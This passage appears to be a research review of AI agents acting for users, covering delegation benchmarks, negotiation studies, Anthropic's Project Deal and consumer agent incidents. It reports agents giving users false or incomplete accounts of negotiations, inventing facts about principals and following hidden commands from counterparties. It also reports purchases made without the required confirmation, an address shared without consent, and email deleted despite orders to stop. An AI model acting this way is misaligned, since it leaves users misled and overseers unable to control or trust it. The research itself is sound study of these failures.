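Questions help less when the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose online checkout keeps timing out, and who asks an agent to make it try the payment again. Most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user hasn't realised this, but the agent could find it out by reading the payment records.

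Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements that the agent could work out from the project's files or by running experiments. The first instruction covers at most two of them, and none in 39 per cent of tasks. An agent can submit its work up to four times. After each failed attempt, a simulated user describes one problem they have run into, such as a customer charged twice, and asks for a fix.

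With full instructions, the eight strongest models met all five requirements on the first attempt in 61 to 83 per cent of tasks. With partial instructions, they did so in 3 to 28 per cent of tasks on the first attempt and 23 to 63 per cent after four attempts. On the first attempt, the share of requirements met was 16 to 34 percentage points higher for agents told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than for agents told to follow it literally.

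The agents often failed to act properly on the user's later feedback. They fixed 45 per cent of reported problems on the next attempt and another 15 per cent on the following one, which left 40 per cent unfixed. The same models had met 84 per cent of the requirements behind those unfixed problems when the opening instruction stated them, so most were within the models' ability. The most common failure was fixing only the case the user described, without finding the rule behind it.

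This comparison does not isolate the effect of receiving requirements one at a time, because the agents also receive different information. The full instruction states a rule, such as "charge each order exactly once", while the user's later message only describes a consequence of breaking it. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give some agents all the rules at once and others the same rules over several messages.

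In an audit of 100 failed attempts, Liu and colleagues found 25 in which the agent made up a rule that differed from the one in the project's documents and stuck to it. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. In ten, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. When Liu and colleagues made three models write a plan before starting, none completed more tasks on the first attempt.

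### Keeping to a mandate under pressure

An agent can also be told what its principal wants and still fail to act on it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests this with negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The simulated principal sets two thresholds. The agent may accept any offer that reaches the higher one, must ask the principal before accepting anything between the two, and must never accept less than the lower one. Some facts and documents are private.

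The benchmark tests the agent in 252 situations, each with seven different tactics by the other side, including false deadlines, requests for private information and commands hidden in a message. To succeed, the agent must reach the right outcome without breaking any of the principal's rules. A simple program that Liu wrote with some inside knowledge of the tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time. The 17 language models had success rates between 6 and 75 per cent, and 48 per cent of the agreements they reached broke at least one rule.

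Most models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. They accepted less than the limit in 1 to 26 per cent of negotiations, and revealed it to the other side in 2 to 80 per cent. In one negotiation with an internet provider, the lowest credit the principal would accept was $145. The agent, a version of Google's Gemma 4, asked for $165. In the same message it threatened a formal complaint unless the provider agreed to "at or above $145", and the provider gave $145.

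In tests on two models, adding one sentence that revealed the limit lost the principal about 30 per cent of the gain above that limit that a good agent could have secured. This is close to a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the limit once it knew the figure. AI agents on the other side often fail to exploit such a disclosure.

Among the tactics that changed only the other side's words, hidden commands lowered the average success rate the most, by 12 points. Agents also lost track of changes. In 30 per cent of situations, the principal raised the lower threshold partway through, and 13 per cent of the agreements reached after that met only the old threshold. All the models had openly available weights and at most 120 billion parameters, and Liu ran them with reasoning off or set low, so stronger models may do much better.

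Principals could in theory prevent some of these failures by staying involved. Earlier studies, including *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban and colleagues, had found that a model works differently with a participating user than with a fixed description, but they involved only one agent and its user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested user involvement in negotiations between two agents, with 11,200 runs across seven bargaining games and eight models. In half the runs, one agent could consult a user played by GPT-5.6 Terra.

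Agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average than agents without one. The gain disappeared when the user replied only "I'll leave it to you", and fell by about half when the user gave real advice only at the start. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from the bargaining advice of the second capable model that played the user. A real person might give worse advice, or know things about their own situation that no model could.

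Agents with a user were also more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed demand, doing so in 17 per cent of negotiations, compared with 3 per cent for agents without a user. One user described their figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. These misrepresentations did little to improve the deals.

Agents gave their own users a false or incomplete account of the negotiation in 13 per cent of cases. The rate was 46 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one game, the agent urged its user to accept a price because the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. These cases do not show that a user's presence makes agents less honest, because an agent cannot misreport to an absent user. The statements agents made to the other side are better evidence. They were false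 or out of bounds in 2.6 per cent of negotiations without a user present and 5.5 per cent with one. Longer negotiations explain about a third of this rise.

The misreports weaken the case for relying on a user to catch mistakes. A user who sees only the agent's account may approve a deal because of the error they were supposed to catch.

### Whether errors build up

If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, as in Williamson's model, an agent that meets each requirement with probability p meets all five with probability p⁵. The TiGanEval results include both the share of requirements met and the share of tasks with all five met, so this calculation can be checked against them. The figures below are for first attempts.

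| Model | Instruction | Requirements met | All five met, at a constant rate | All five actually met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full | 89% | 55% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Full | 84% | 42% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | Full | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Partial | 49% | 3% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | Partial | 69% | 15% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Partial | 66% | 13% | 25% |

With both full and partial instructions, all eight of the strongest models completed more tasks than multiplying their average success rates on individual requirements would predict. This is because an agent that misses one requirement is more likely to miss others on the same task. One reason is that some tasks are much harder than others. With full instructions, the models completed an average of 89 per cent of software tasks but only 49 per cent of research tasks.

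SWE-Clar fits this pattern but is weaker evidence. Whichever model the agents used, their software met at most 91 per cent of the requirements they had correctly explained in the quiz. With about five requirements per task, an agent that met requirements at a constant rate of 91 per cent would pass about 62 per cent of tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 per cent, but the margin of error is 58 to 76 per cent.

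A small rate of missed requirements still becomes a large rate of failed tasks when a task passes only if every requirement is met. With full instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 11 per cent of requirements but failed 36 per cent of tasks. How much a failure matters to the principal depends on which requirement the agent missed. A shop that charges customers twice and one that formats receipts badly both count as failures here, but the first may be worse than no shop, while the second is nearly as good as a perfect one.

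These figures provide little evidence about whether early mistakes cause later ones, because the five requirements are not steps in a chain. The repeated attempts in TiGanEval are a little closer to one. The average share of requirements met rose between the first and fourth attempts for each of the eight strongest models. If mistakes generally led to more mistakes, as in the worst case described by Ross and Bagnell, an agent's work should often have got worse from one attempt to the next. Breaking something that had worked before was the main problem in only four of the 100 audited failures. Agents did stick to rules they had made up early on, but there is little sign that these errors led to others.

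Four attempts, with a user pointing out problems, make an easy test. A harder one would lengthen the same task from five steps to 50, have the agent work without help, and record every error and any earlier error that caused it. Researchers could then see whether the error rate per step rises after the first mistake, which a final score cannot show. The same records would show how often one agent in a team repairs another's mistake, as the lead agent did in the X-ray experiments.

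### What simulated users leave out

Apart from the shopping experiment, all the tests of incomplete instructions and mandates used a program in place of a human user. In Ambig-SWE and SWE-Clar, the simulated user has the full requirements in writing and answers every question. In SWE-Clar, another AI agent also checks each answer before the coding agent sees it. Real clients sometimes ignore a question, answer a different one or reply "whatever you think is best", so asking probably helps less in practice.

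Simulated instructions can also be harder to work with than real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened descriptions with incomplete ones that real people wrote. The real ones contained more code, error messages and links, which an agent can use. Real people also volunteer information.

A bigger difference is that the requirements are usually settled before the test begins. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients added requirements after their first request. On average, 69 per cent of these additions came in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest came later. Where clients changed their minds, the researchers used the final version. The simulated client therefore knows from the start what the real client may have worked out only after seeing some of the software.

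The users in TiGanEval learn as they go, but only about fixed facts, such as whether a customer was charged twice. The MIT students whose social security numbers influenced what they would pay for a keyboard had no such fact to discover, so nobody could have written an answer key in advance. For software tasks, researchers could get closer to real delegation by having the original clients answer the agents' questions and judge the results, and by recording which requirements the clients changed after seeing the work.

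## Observations of agents and recommender systems in use

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees judged real purchases and sales that AI agents had made for them. The trades took place in Project Deal, a week-long market that Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office. Anthropic published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agent should bargain. The answers shaped each agent's instructions, and every employee had $100 to spend.

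The agents then listed goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system. Nobody could step in once trading had begun, and the agents could not refer a decision back to their principals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

Agents can evidently complete trades like these, but how well they chose is harder to judge. The employees did not trade for themselves under the same conditions, or pick from the listings before seeing what their agents had bought. Without either comparison, there is no way to calculate a match rate or loss. The study instead recorded the employees' opinions. They rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

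### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and the employees did not learn which until they had completed a survey. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, differences in what people wanted or owned cannot easily explain the results.

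| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.1 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so a difference of $2.50 is about a fifth of a typical price. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Employees took part in about five deals each, so using the weaker model cost a person roughly $13, plus whatever they would have gained from the two missing deals. As in the car negotiations, only the missing deals are a loss to the group as a whole.

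People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice any disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as Opus users did, 4.06 against 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if 70 per cent of such people preferred Opus, a test of this size would give a non-significant result about half the time, so some of the employees may have noticed. But they saw the results of all four runs side by side, whereas an ordinary customer who gets $38 for a broken bicycle can't see that they could have had $65.

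### The second snowboard

One Claude agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had modeled his preferences so accurately. One coincidence is weak evidence of that, since an agent looking for any snowboard might have found only one on sale. Even if the agent had read his taste correctly, knowing it better would not have helped, because what he wanted depended on what he already owned, which the agent apparently did not know.

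The second snowboard is like a second accounting course for a Wharton student who wanted only one. Wharton's form let students report that preference, but a list of weights on length, stiffness and price cannot express it, even if the weights are accurate.

Some agents also invented facts about their principals. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Claude may have slipped into playing a person chatting online. The outing went ahead and nobody was harmed, but inventing facts in a tenancy application could do harm.

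### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some employees asked their agents to negotiate hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found an effect of about $1, which was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. By contrast, Imas and colleagues found that the results of their car negotiations depended heavily on who had written the instructions.

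The sample may have been too small to show how hard bargaining affected what buyers paid. The published p-value implies that hard-bargaining buyers could plausibly have paid from about $3 less to about $4.50 more than other buyers. The $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus falls inside that range, so at least for buyers, the data cannot support the study's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

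The two studies also measured different things. For Project Deal, Claude read the interviews and labelled each person's instructions as aggressive or not. An instruction to "negotiate hard" expresses an attitude, whereas the car playbooks could set out specific tactics. The nearest equivalent in Project Deal was the asking price, and the adjustment removed its effect. What people told their agents did matter if naming a higher price made an agent hold out for more, but not if those sellers just owned better things.

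Another possibility is that Claude evened out differences in people's skill by interviewing them, while participants in the car experiment wrote and rehearsed their own playbooks. There was also less to haggle over in a $12 sale than in a car deal with $4,000 to divide. Researchers could test this by sending the same person's agent into parallel markets with different instructions, as Project Deal did with different models.

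The results come from 69 volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues, which is a weak basis for generalising. Some were plainly taking part for fun, including one who had their agent talk like a cowboy down on his luck. The market had few of the pressures of a real one, such as sellers who set out to exploit the buyer's agent. The researchers also work for the company that sells the models. They did publish unfavourable results, including the disadvantage to customers with the cheaper model, but they chose what to measure and did not test whether people would have done better without an agent.

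### Requests that assistants misread

Early in 2025, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, Washington Post, 2025). Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart and bought a dozen there with a card saved in Fowler's account. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43, but Operator told Fowler it had spent $19.68.

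Which eggs were cheapest was partly a matter of interpretation, since a minimum order can cost more than a delivery fee, but Operator clearly should not have bought any. Fowler had asked only for a search, and OpenAI's rules required Operator to get his confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI accepted that Operator had made a mistake. According to AARP, the company now says that ChatGPT's agent mode will ask before making a purchase, a safeguard much like the one that failed in this case.

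In the same trial, Operator offered Fowler an internet plan for $13 a month, but the page showed a plan costing $13 less than the $68 he was paying. Operator had misread the offer rather than his preferences, so better elicitation would not have prevented the error. When Fowler asked for the full price, Operator gave the correct figure and added that it would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

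A keyboard sale in Toronto in September 2026 again raised the question of permission. Matt Robb had listed the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for CA$15, and Muse, Meta's new personal agent, accepted a low offer and arranged an evening pickup. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports that the buyer waited outside Robb's building from about 9:15 to 9:38 p.m. and received the message "Yep I'm here!" while Robb was unavailable.

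Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) reports that Robb told the Guardian he had entered his address as the pickup location but had not allowed Muse to give it to buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he says that a standing message setting let Muse arrange the visit, and that he had expected to approve it first. A friend handling the sale would have checked that someone would be at home, even though a pickup address is arguably there to be passed on to buyers.

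Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* suggests that Muse treated permission for the task as approval of each step, but adds that only logs or an explanation from Meta could establish the cause. Muse later wrote that it had never asked for consent. This account may be unreliable because Muse was describing its own behavior after the event, and some agents in the bargaining tests by Pan and colleagues gave their own users inaccurate reports.

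Other requests left something out. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a New York Times story about Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. Heyneman seems to have left out only the price, which was the one thing the Melbourne traveller mentioned. The founder of Tasklet, the company behind the agent, said that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. If that happened here, Heyneman's report was inconsistent rather than incomplete. Vague requests can also simply produce dull suggestions, as in the title of Soper and Day (2025), *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*.

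Assistants can also fail to follow clear instructions. In Tom's Guide's *I gave ChatGPT, Gemini, and Alexa the same school supply list*, a mother told the three assistants to skip anything optional. Alexa+ added headphones and a computer mouse anyway, and its basket came to $251.48, against $92.55 for ChatGPT's. The assistants used different shops, which may explain part of the gap. She checked the basket before paying, so the mistake cost her nothing. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that in February 2026 an AI assistant called OpenClaw began mass-deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, while she sent it messages ordering it to stop.

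### Why cases give no error rate

A case report can show that a kind of mistake is possible. The egg purchase shows a little more, because OpenAI confirmed that it happened despite a rule against it. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records one purchase and doesn't count the times people used Operator without trouble. The Guardian reports that people have downloaded Muse 3 million times, but downloads don't measure how many sales it has handled.

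Without such counts, the number of reported cases can make the more reliable assistant look worse. Suppose one assistant makes a million purchases and gets 1 per cent wrong, while another makes 10,000 and gets 10 per cent wrong. If reporters hear about the same share of each assistant's mistakes, the first will produce ten times as many stories.

Reporters don't hear about a representative sample of cases either. Fowler and Robb review technology for a living, and Yue works on AI safety. People like them try agents early and have an audience when something goes wrong. One event can then look like several, as happened when many outlets retold the Muse sale. People are unlikely to contact a newspaper because an agent paid $3 too much for batteries, and Project Deal suggests that the customer may never find out. Published cases may therefore make dramatic mistakes look more common than they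 are, and small ones rarer.

Companies' terms show that they expect AI agents to make mistakes, but not how many. Walmart warns that its AI features "may misunderstand" what customers enter (Wilkins, *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake*). Target changed its terms in March 2026 so that purchases by its planned shopping agent count as authorised by the customer. Customers can still return the goods (Thubron, *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*). American Express, by contrast, has promised eligible cardholders protection from charges caused by agent error. Retailers could compare return rates for goods bought by agents and goods people bought themselves, but this would miss the things people keep because returning them is too much trouble. A proper estimate needs a random sample of delegated purchases in which each buyer, before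 seeing what the agent bought, says what they would have chosen.

### What clicks reveal about wants

Recommender systems choose the posts, videos or products each user sees. Their owners have records of nearly everything users do on the platform, but seldom know whether users were glad they did it.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that optimizes for engagement to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope someone takes the bowl away. In the paper's model, a user has a thoughtful self that decides whether to open the app and would leave once satisfied. The user also has an impulsive self that moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, without considering whether to stop.

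Suppose each item is worth 2 to the user's thoughtful self while that self is interested, and takes time worth 1. If the thoughtful self stays interested after each item with probability q, it wants to see 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains a net 1 from each. Once that interest ends, impulse keeps the user on the feed for another item with probability p each time. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, and the thoughtful self loses 1 on each. The table applies these formulas to four feeds.

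| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As hard to put down as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the number of items viewed cannot distinguish the second feed from the last. Engagement climbs steadily up to the last feed, but if the platform makes that feed any harder to put down, the user foresees a net loss and stops opening the app, and engagement drops to zero. This happens even though the platform in the model aims only to make the user happy, because it treats behaviour as a report of preferences.

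Content that is hard to put down can also be better content. If an item's value rises from 2 to 3 as p, the measure of how hard it is to put down, goes from 0 to 1, the user does best at a p of about 0.68, viewing 12 items for a net value of almost 15. Maximising engagement would push p to about 0.95, where the user views almost 30 items and gains nothing. The model is built on the assumption that the thoughtful self's preferences are the real ones, so it can't be used to settle whether an evening the user enjoyed was wasted.

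Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. Each user then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

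Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the recent set. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Engagement was therefore a fair if weak guide to what people said they wanted for most content, but it was misleading for politics, where the algorithm favoured much angrier tweets.

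Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's answers. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as under Twitter's algorithm. Users who say no to each tweet from the other side may still not think it is good for them to see only their own. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Re-ranking about twenty tweets also could not show what a platform might do with millions.

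Because Twitter earned money from attention, the study cannot show whether it misjudged what users wanted or pursued a goal they didn't share. A personal shopping agent may have better evidence, because people usually think harder before spending $30 than before lingering on a tweet. But once the agent does the buying, its record of the principal's purchases increasingly reflects its own decisions. It could then treat those decisions as evidence of the principal's preferences, and infer that the man with two snowboards might enjoy a third.

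## Trials of methods for eliciting preferences and deciding when to ask

An agent that doesn't know what a traveller wants can often ask, but it has to decide whether the answer is worth the traveller's time. Suppose an agent finds a flight that costs $120 less than the usual one but has a long layover. A traveller who doesn't mind the layover gains $120. One who does mind is $300 worse off after counting the saving. The agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that this traveller doesn't mind.

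If the agent buys the cheaper flight without asking, the traveller loses an average of $174, which is 70 per cent of $300 minus 30 per cent of $120. The agent would do better to buy the usual flight. If it asks first, it can buy the cheaper flight only when the traveller doesn't mind, for an average gain of 30 per cent of $120, or $36. The question is worth asking if the traveller values the time and trouble of answering at less than $36.

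Under the general rule, the agent should ask a question if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the burden of asking. The gain is the average value of the choices the agent would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the average value of the best choice it could make without asking. A question that cannot change the choice therefore has no value under this rule.

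| Chance that the traveller doesn't mind | Better choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Usual flight | $6 |
| 30% | Usual flight | $36 |
| 71% | Either | $86 |
| 95% | Cheaper flight | $15 |

These figures assume that the traveller always answers correctly. If the traveller is right 90 per cent of the time, the value of asking at a 30 per cent chance drops from $36 to about $11, because a mistaken "I don't mind" costs so much. If the traveller's accuracy is below about 85 per cent, the agent should buy the usual flight whatever the answer.

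Interviewing people before they delegate anything can be worthwhile because an answer can be used more than once. If the traveller makes five such trips and their preference stays the same, one question is worth up to $180.

### Interviews by a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested such interviews on 388 people. The study covered which online articles people would like to read, when they think it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they think a website should accept. Each person spent up to five minutes on one method. Some answered questions from GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples it had made up. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the article topic only, labelled examples from an existing collection. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements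 on new cases.

In most comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the study was too small to rule out chance for the bread question. People generally found yes-or-no questions less mentally demanding than writing. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

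Li and colleagues describe the designer's aim as minimizing a weighted sum of the user's effort and the model's disagreement with the user. Their experiment gave each method five minutes, so it can't be used to determine when an interview should stop. It also measured how well GPT-4 predicted people's answers, which is weak evidence of how much a wrong prediction would harm them.

Later work suggests that the questions may matter less than what the model infers from the replies. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers looked for contractors. Most of the benefit came from having a language model read what the customers had written, and follow-up questions added little. The article notes that different prompts might have produced better questions. But questions helped the coding agents in SWE-Clar a great deal, probably because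 the clients' first requests omitted details the agents could not have guessed.

### Proxies that answer on a person's behalf

A language model can also answer for a person when a system needs far more answers than anyone wants to give. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, using auctions of six items, such as headphones and tablets. Bidders could want any of 64 combinations of the items. Each bidder had a proxy that asked them questions and bid for them. The researchers counted how many interactions each type of proxy needed before the auction reached 75 per cent of the highest possible total value.

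| Proxy | Interactions needed |
|---|---|
| Asks about values and prices in a fixed way, with no language model | About 10 |
| Uses a language model to choose among the same kinds of question | About 10 |
| Also guesses the value of combinations it has not asked about | 4 |
| Also starts with one open question | 2 |

Choosing questions more cleverly made little difference. The first big improvement came when the proxies guessed what the bidder had not said. They reduced their guesses by a quarter to avoid overbidding, a rough correction for the kind of overestimate Smith and Winkler described. In a longer test, a hybrid proxy switched back to the fixed method after ten rounds and still eventually reached the best allocation.

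GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders and also played their proxies, which may have made the bidders' values easier for the proxies to guess. A Google model given the same descriptions of the bidders produced similar values, but those descriptions already included dollar amounts for some combinations. The count also treats answering an open question as no more work than naming one price, and few people would agree with that.

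Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, used a language model to answer, on students' behalf, the schedule comparisons that students answered themselves in earlier versions of their course-allocation system. A student fills in the usual form and writes one description of what they want. The model reads the description and answers about 300 comparisons, and the system uses its answers to correct the form.

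In simulations, having a proxy answer comparisons for students raised the value of the average student's schedule by 19 per cent over using the form alone. Having students answer 20 comparisons themselves raised it by 14 per cent. The proxy, a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B), chose the schedule the student would have preferred in about 72 per cent of comparisons. About a quarter of the students got a worse schedule than the form would have given them.

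The researchers also replaced the proxy with simulated answers of known accuracy to see how much error the system could tolerate.

| Correct answers | Change in the value of the schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26% |
| 65% | +18% |
| 60% | +4% |
| 55% | −14% |

The researchers had proved that, in principle, the student's true preferences fit the proxy's answers best as long as more than half of those answers are correct. In practice, an accuracy of 55 per cent did harm. When Llama answered without first listing the relevant courses and preferences, its accuracy fell to about 60 per cent and the benefit nearly disappeared.

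Llama's real answers also helped less than simulated answers that were slightly less accurate. A likely reason is that the simulated mistakes were independent, while a model that misreads a student's description can repeat the same mistake in dozens of comparisons.

Real students would probably gain less. Another copy of Llama wrote the descriptions from a full list of each simulated student's values, so these students forgot nothing. The simulation therefore tests synthesis limits much better than articulation limits. Like the team's earlier simulations, it may also overstate how many mistakes students make on the form. When Soumalias and colleagues roughly halved these mistakes, the gain fell to about 4 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

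Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, had real people describe in writing their tastes in roles they might be assigned. A language model then turned each description into numbers showing how strongly the person preferred each role. The researchers used these numbers in several allocation procedures. In the simplest, people pick in a random order, so the procedure needs only their rankings of the roles. Another, the Hylland–Zeckhauser procedure, gives everyone the same artificial budget to spend on chances of getting each role. It requires information on how strongly people prefer one role to another, which Wharton students found harder to report than a ranking.

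### What most people would choose

All these methods start by learning something about the person. The agent in the flight example also needed the probability that the traveller didn't mind (30 per cent), which it could not get from the traveller without asking. Language models may be a reasonable source of such estimates, because they are trained on so much text about what people like.

Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans the same choices between pairs of life stories, testing the model before they published any of the human results. When the model reasoned first, it picked the same life as a given person about 68 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 61 per cent of the time. After allowing for random answers, the researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs, depending on whether it reasoned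 before answering.

By the study's estimates, an agent that always sided with the majority would match about 71 per cent of people's choices, while one that knew each person's settled preference would match about 85 per cent. Personal information could therefore add up to 14 percentage points, but telling GPT-5.4 a person's age, gender, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve its results. Adding their answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, money, risk and long life didn't help either. Other questions might have helped, since a general attitude to hardship is very different from a choice between two particular lives.

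When the model answered immediately, the dollar values it placed on a longer life and on avoiding hardship at work were within 50 per cent of people's. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but those values were 50 to 150 per cent away from people's. The immediate answers also depended on which story came first. This effect was about five times as strong as in people and in the opposite direction. An agent could use such a model to estimate how many travellers hate long layovers, but it would need to vary the order of the options and check the results against real people.

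### Treating the instruction as evidence

An agent can also learn more from an instruction it already has. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which an agent treats its stated objective as evidence about what its designer wanted. An agent can likewise treat a traveller's request for the "cheapest flight" as evidence about what the traveller wants.

The agent first lists the goals the traveller might have. Here, the traveller may care only about the fare or may also mind long layovers. The agent estimates how likely a traveller with each goal would be to write "cheapest flight", given the flights they probably had in mind. The method assumes that people usually give instructions that would work well in the situations they are thinking of. The agent then updates its beliefs about the goal and chooses a flight, allowing for its remaining uncertainty.

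Suppose the traveller was thinking of their usual flights, which all have short layovers. "Cheapest flight" would have worked well whether or not they mind long layovers, so the request provides no evidence about that preference. The chance that the traveller doesn't mind stays at 30 per cent, and the agent should ask before buying a flight with a long layover.

Suppose the traveller wrote the same words while looking at a list that clearly showed the long layover. Someone who didn't mind the layover might write them 80 per cent of the time, and someone who did mind might write them carelessly 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this traveller doesn't mind rises to 77 per cent. If the agent couldn't ask, it should now buy the cheaper flight. The value of asking also rises, from $36 to about $68, because the instruction has turned a fairly clear decision into a close one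 and a mistake would still cost $300.

This method can fail if the agent has an inaccurate model of the person. If the booking page had hidden the layover but the agent assumed the traveller had seen it, the agent would still arrive at 77 per cent when the right figure was 30. It would buy the cheaper flight, and such travellers would lose an average of $174. A user who deliberately exaggerates, like the one who wanted a funny email, also breaks the assumption that people mean what they say. The agent also cannot infer a goal it never listed, such as avoiding a country where the traveller would need a visa, however much evidence it has.

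Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that watching the traveller for longer may not fix a wrong model. The agents in TiGanEval did better when told to treat the instruction as evidence, but they could consult project files, and few travellers have similar documentation.

### Delegating despite different values

Even after an interview and a careful reading of the instructions, an agent will probably not want exactly what its principal wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when the principal should delegate anyway, considering how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach (the choices it has access to).

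One theorem on delegation assumes that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible options is rich enough. Under these conditions, the principal should delegate every possible decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead the principal to adopt the agent's preferences. Whenever the principal would then prefer one option to another, the agent must prefer it too. If they disagreed about even one pair of options, someone could construct a decision that depended on that disagreement, and the principal would do better to make it personally.

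Delegating one type of decision requires much less. In one example, a principal who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely may be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The agent forecasts either 60 or 40 per cent. These forecasts are far too cautious, because it always rains after a forecast of 60 per cent and never after one of 40 per cent. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the agent buys it exactly when it will rain. If it costs 90 cents, the agent never buys it, but neither would the principal acting alone. At any price, delegating does at least as well as the principal deciding without the forecast. A principal who can hear the forecast first does better still by deciding personally, because after a 60 per cent forecast the principal would want to pay 90 cents and the agent would refuse.

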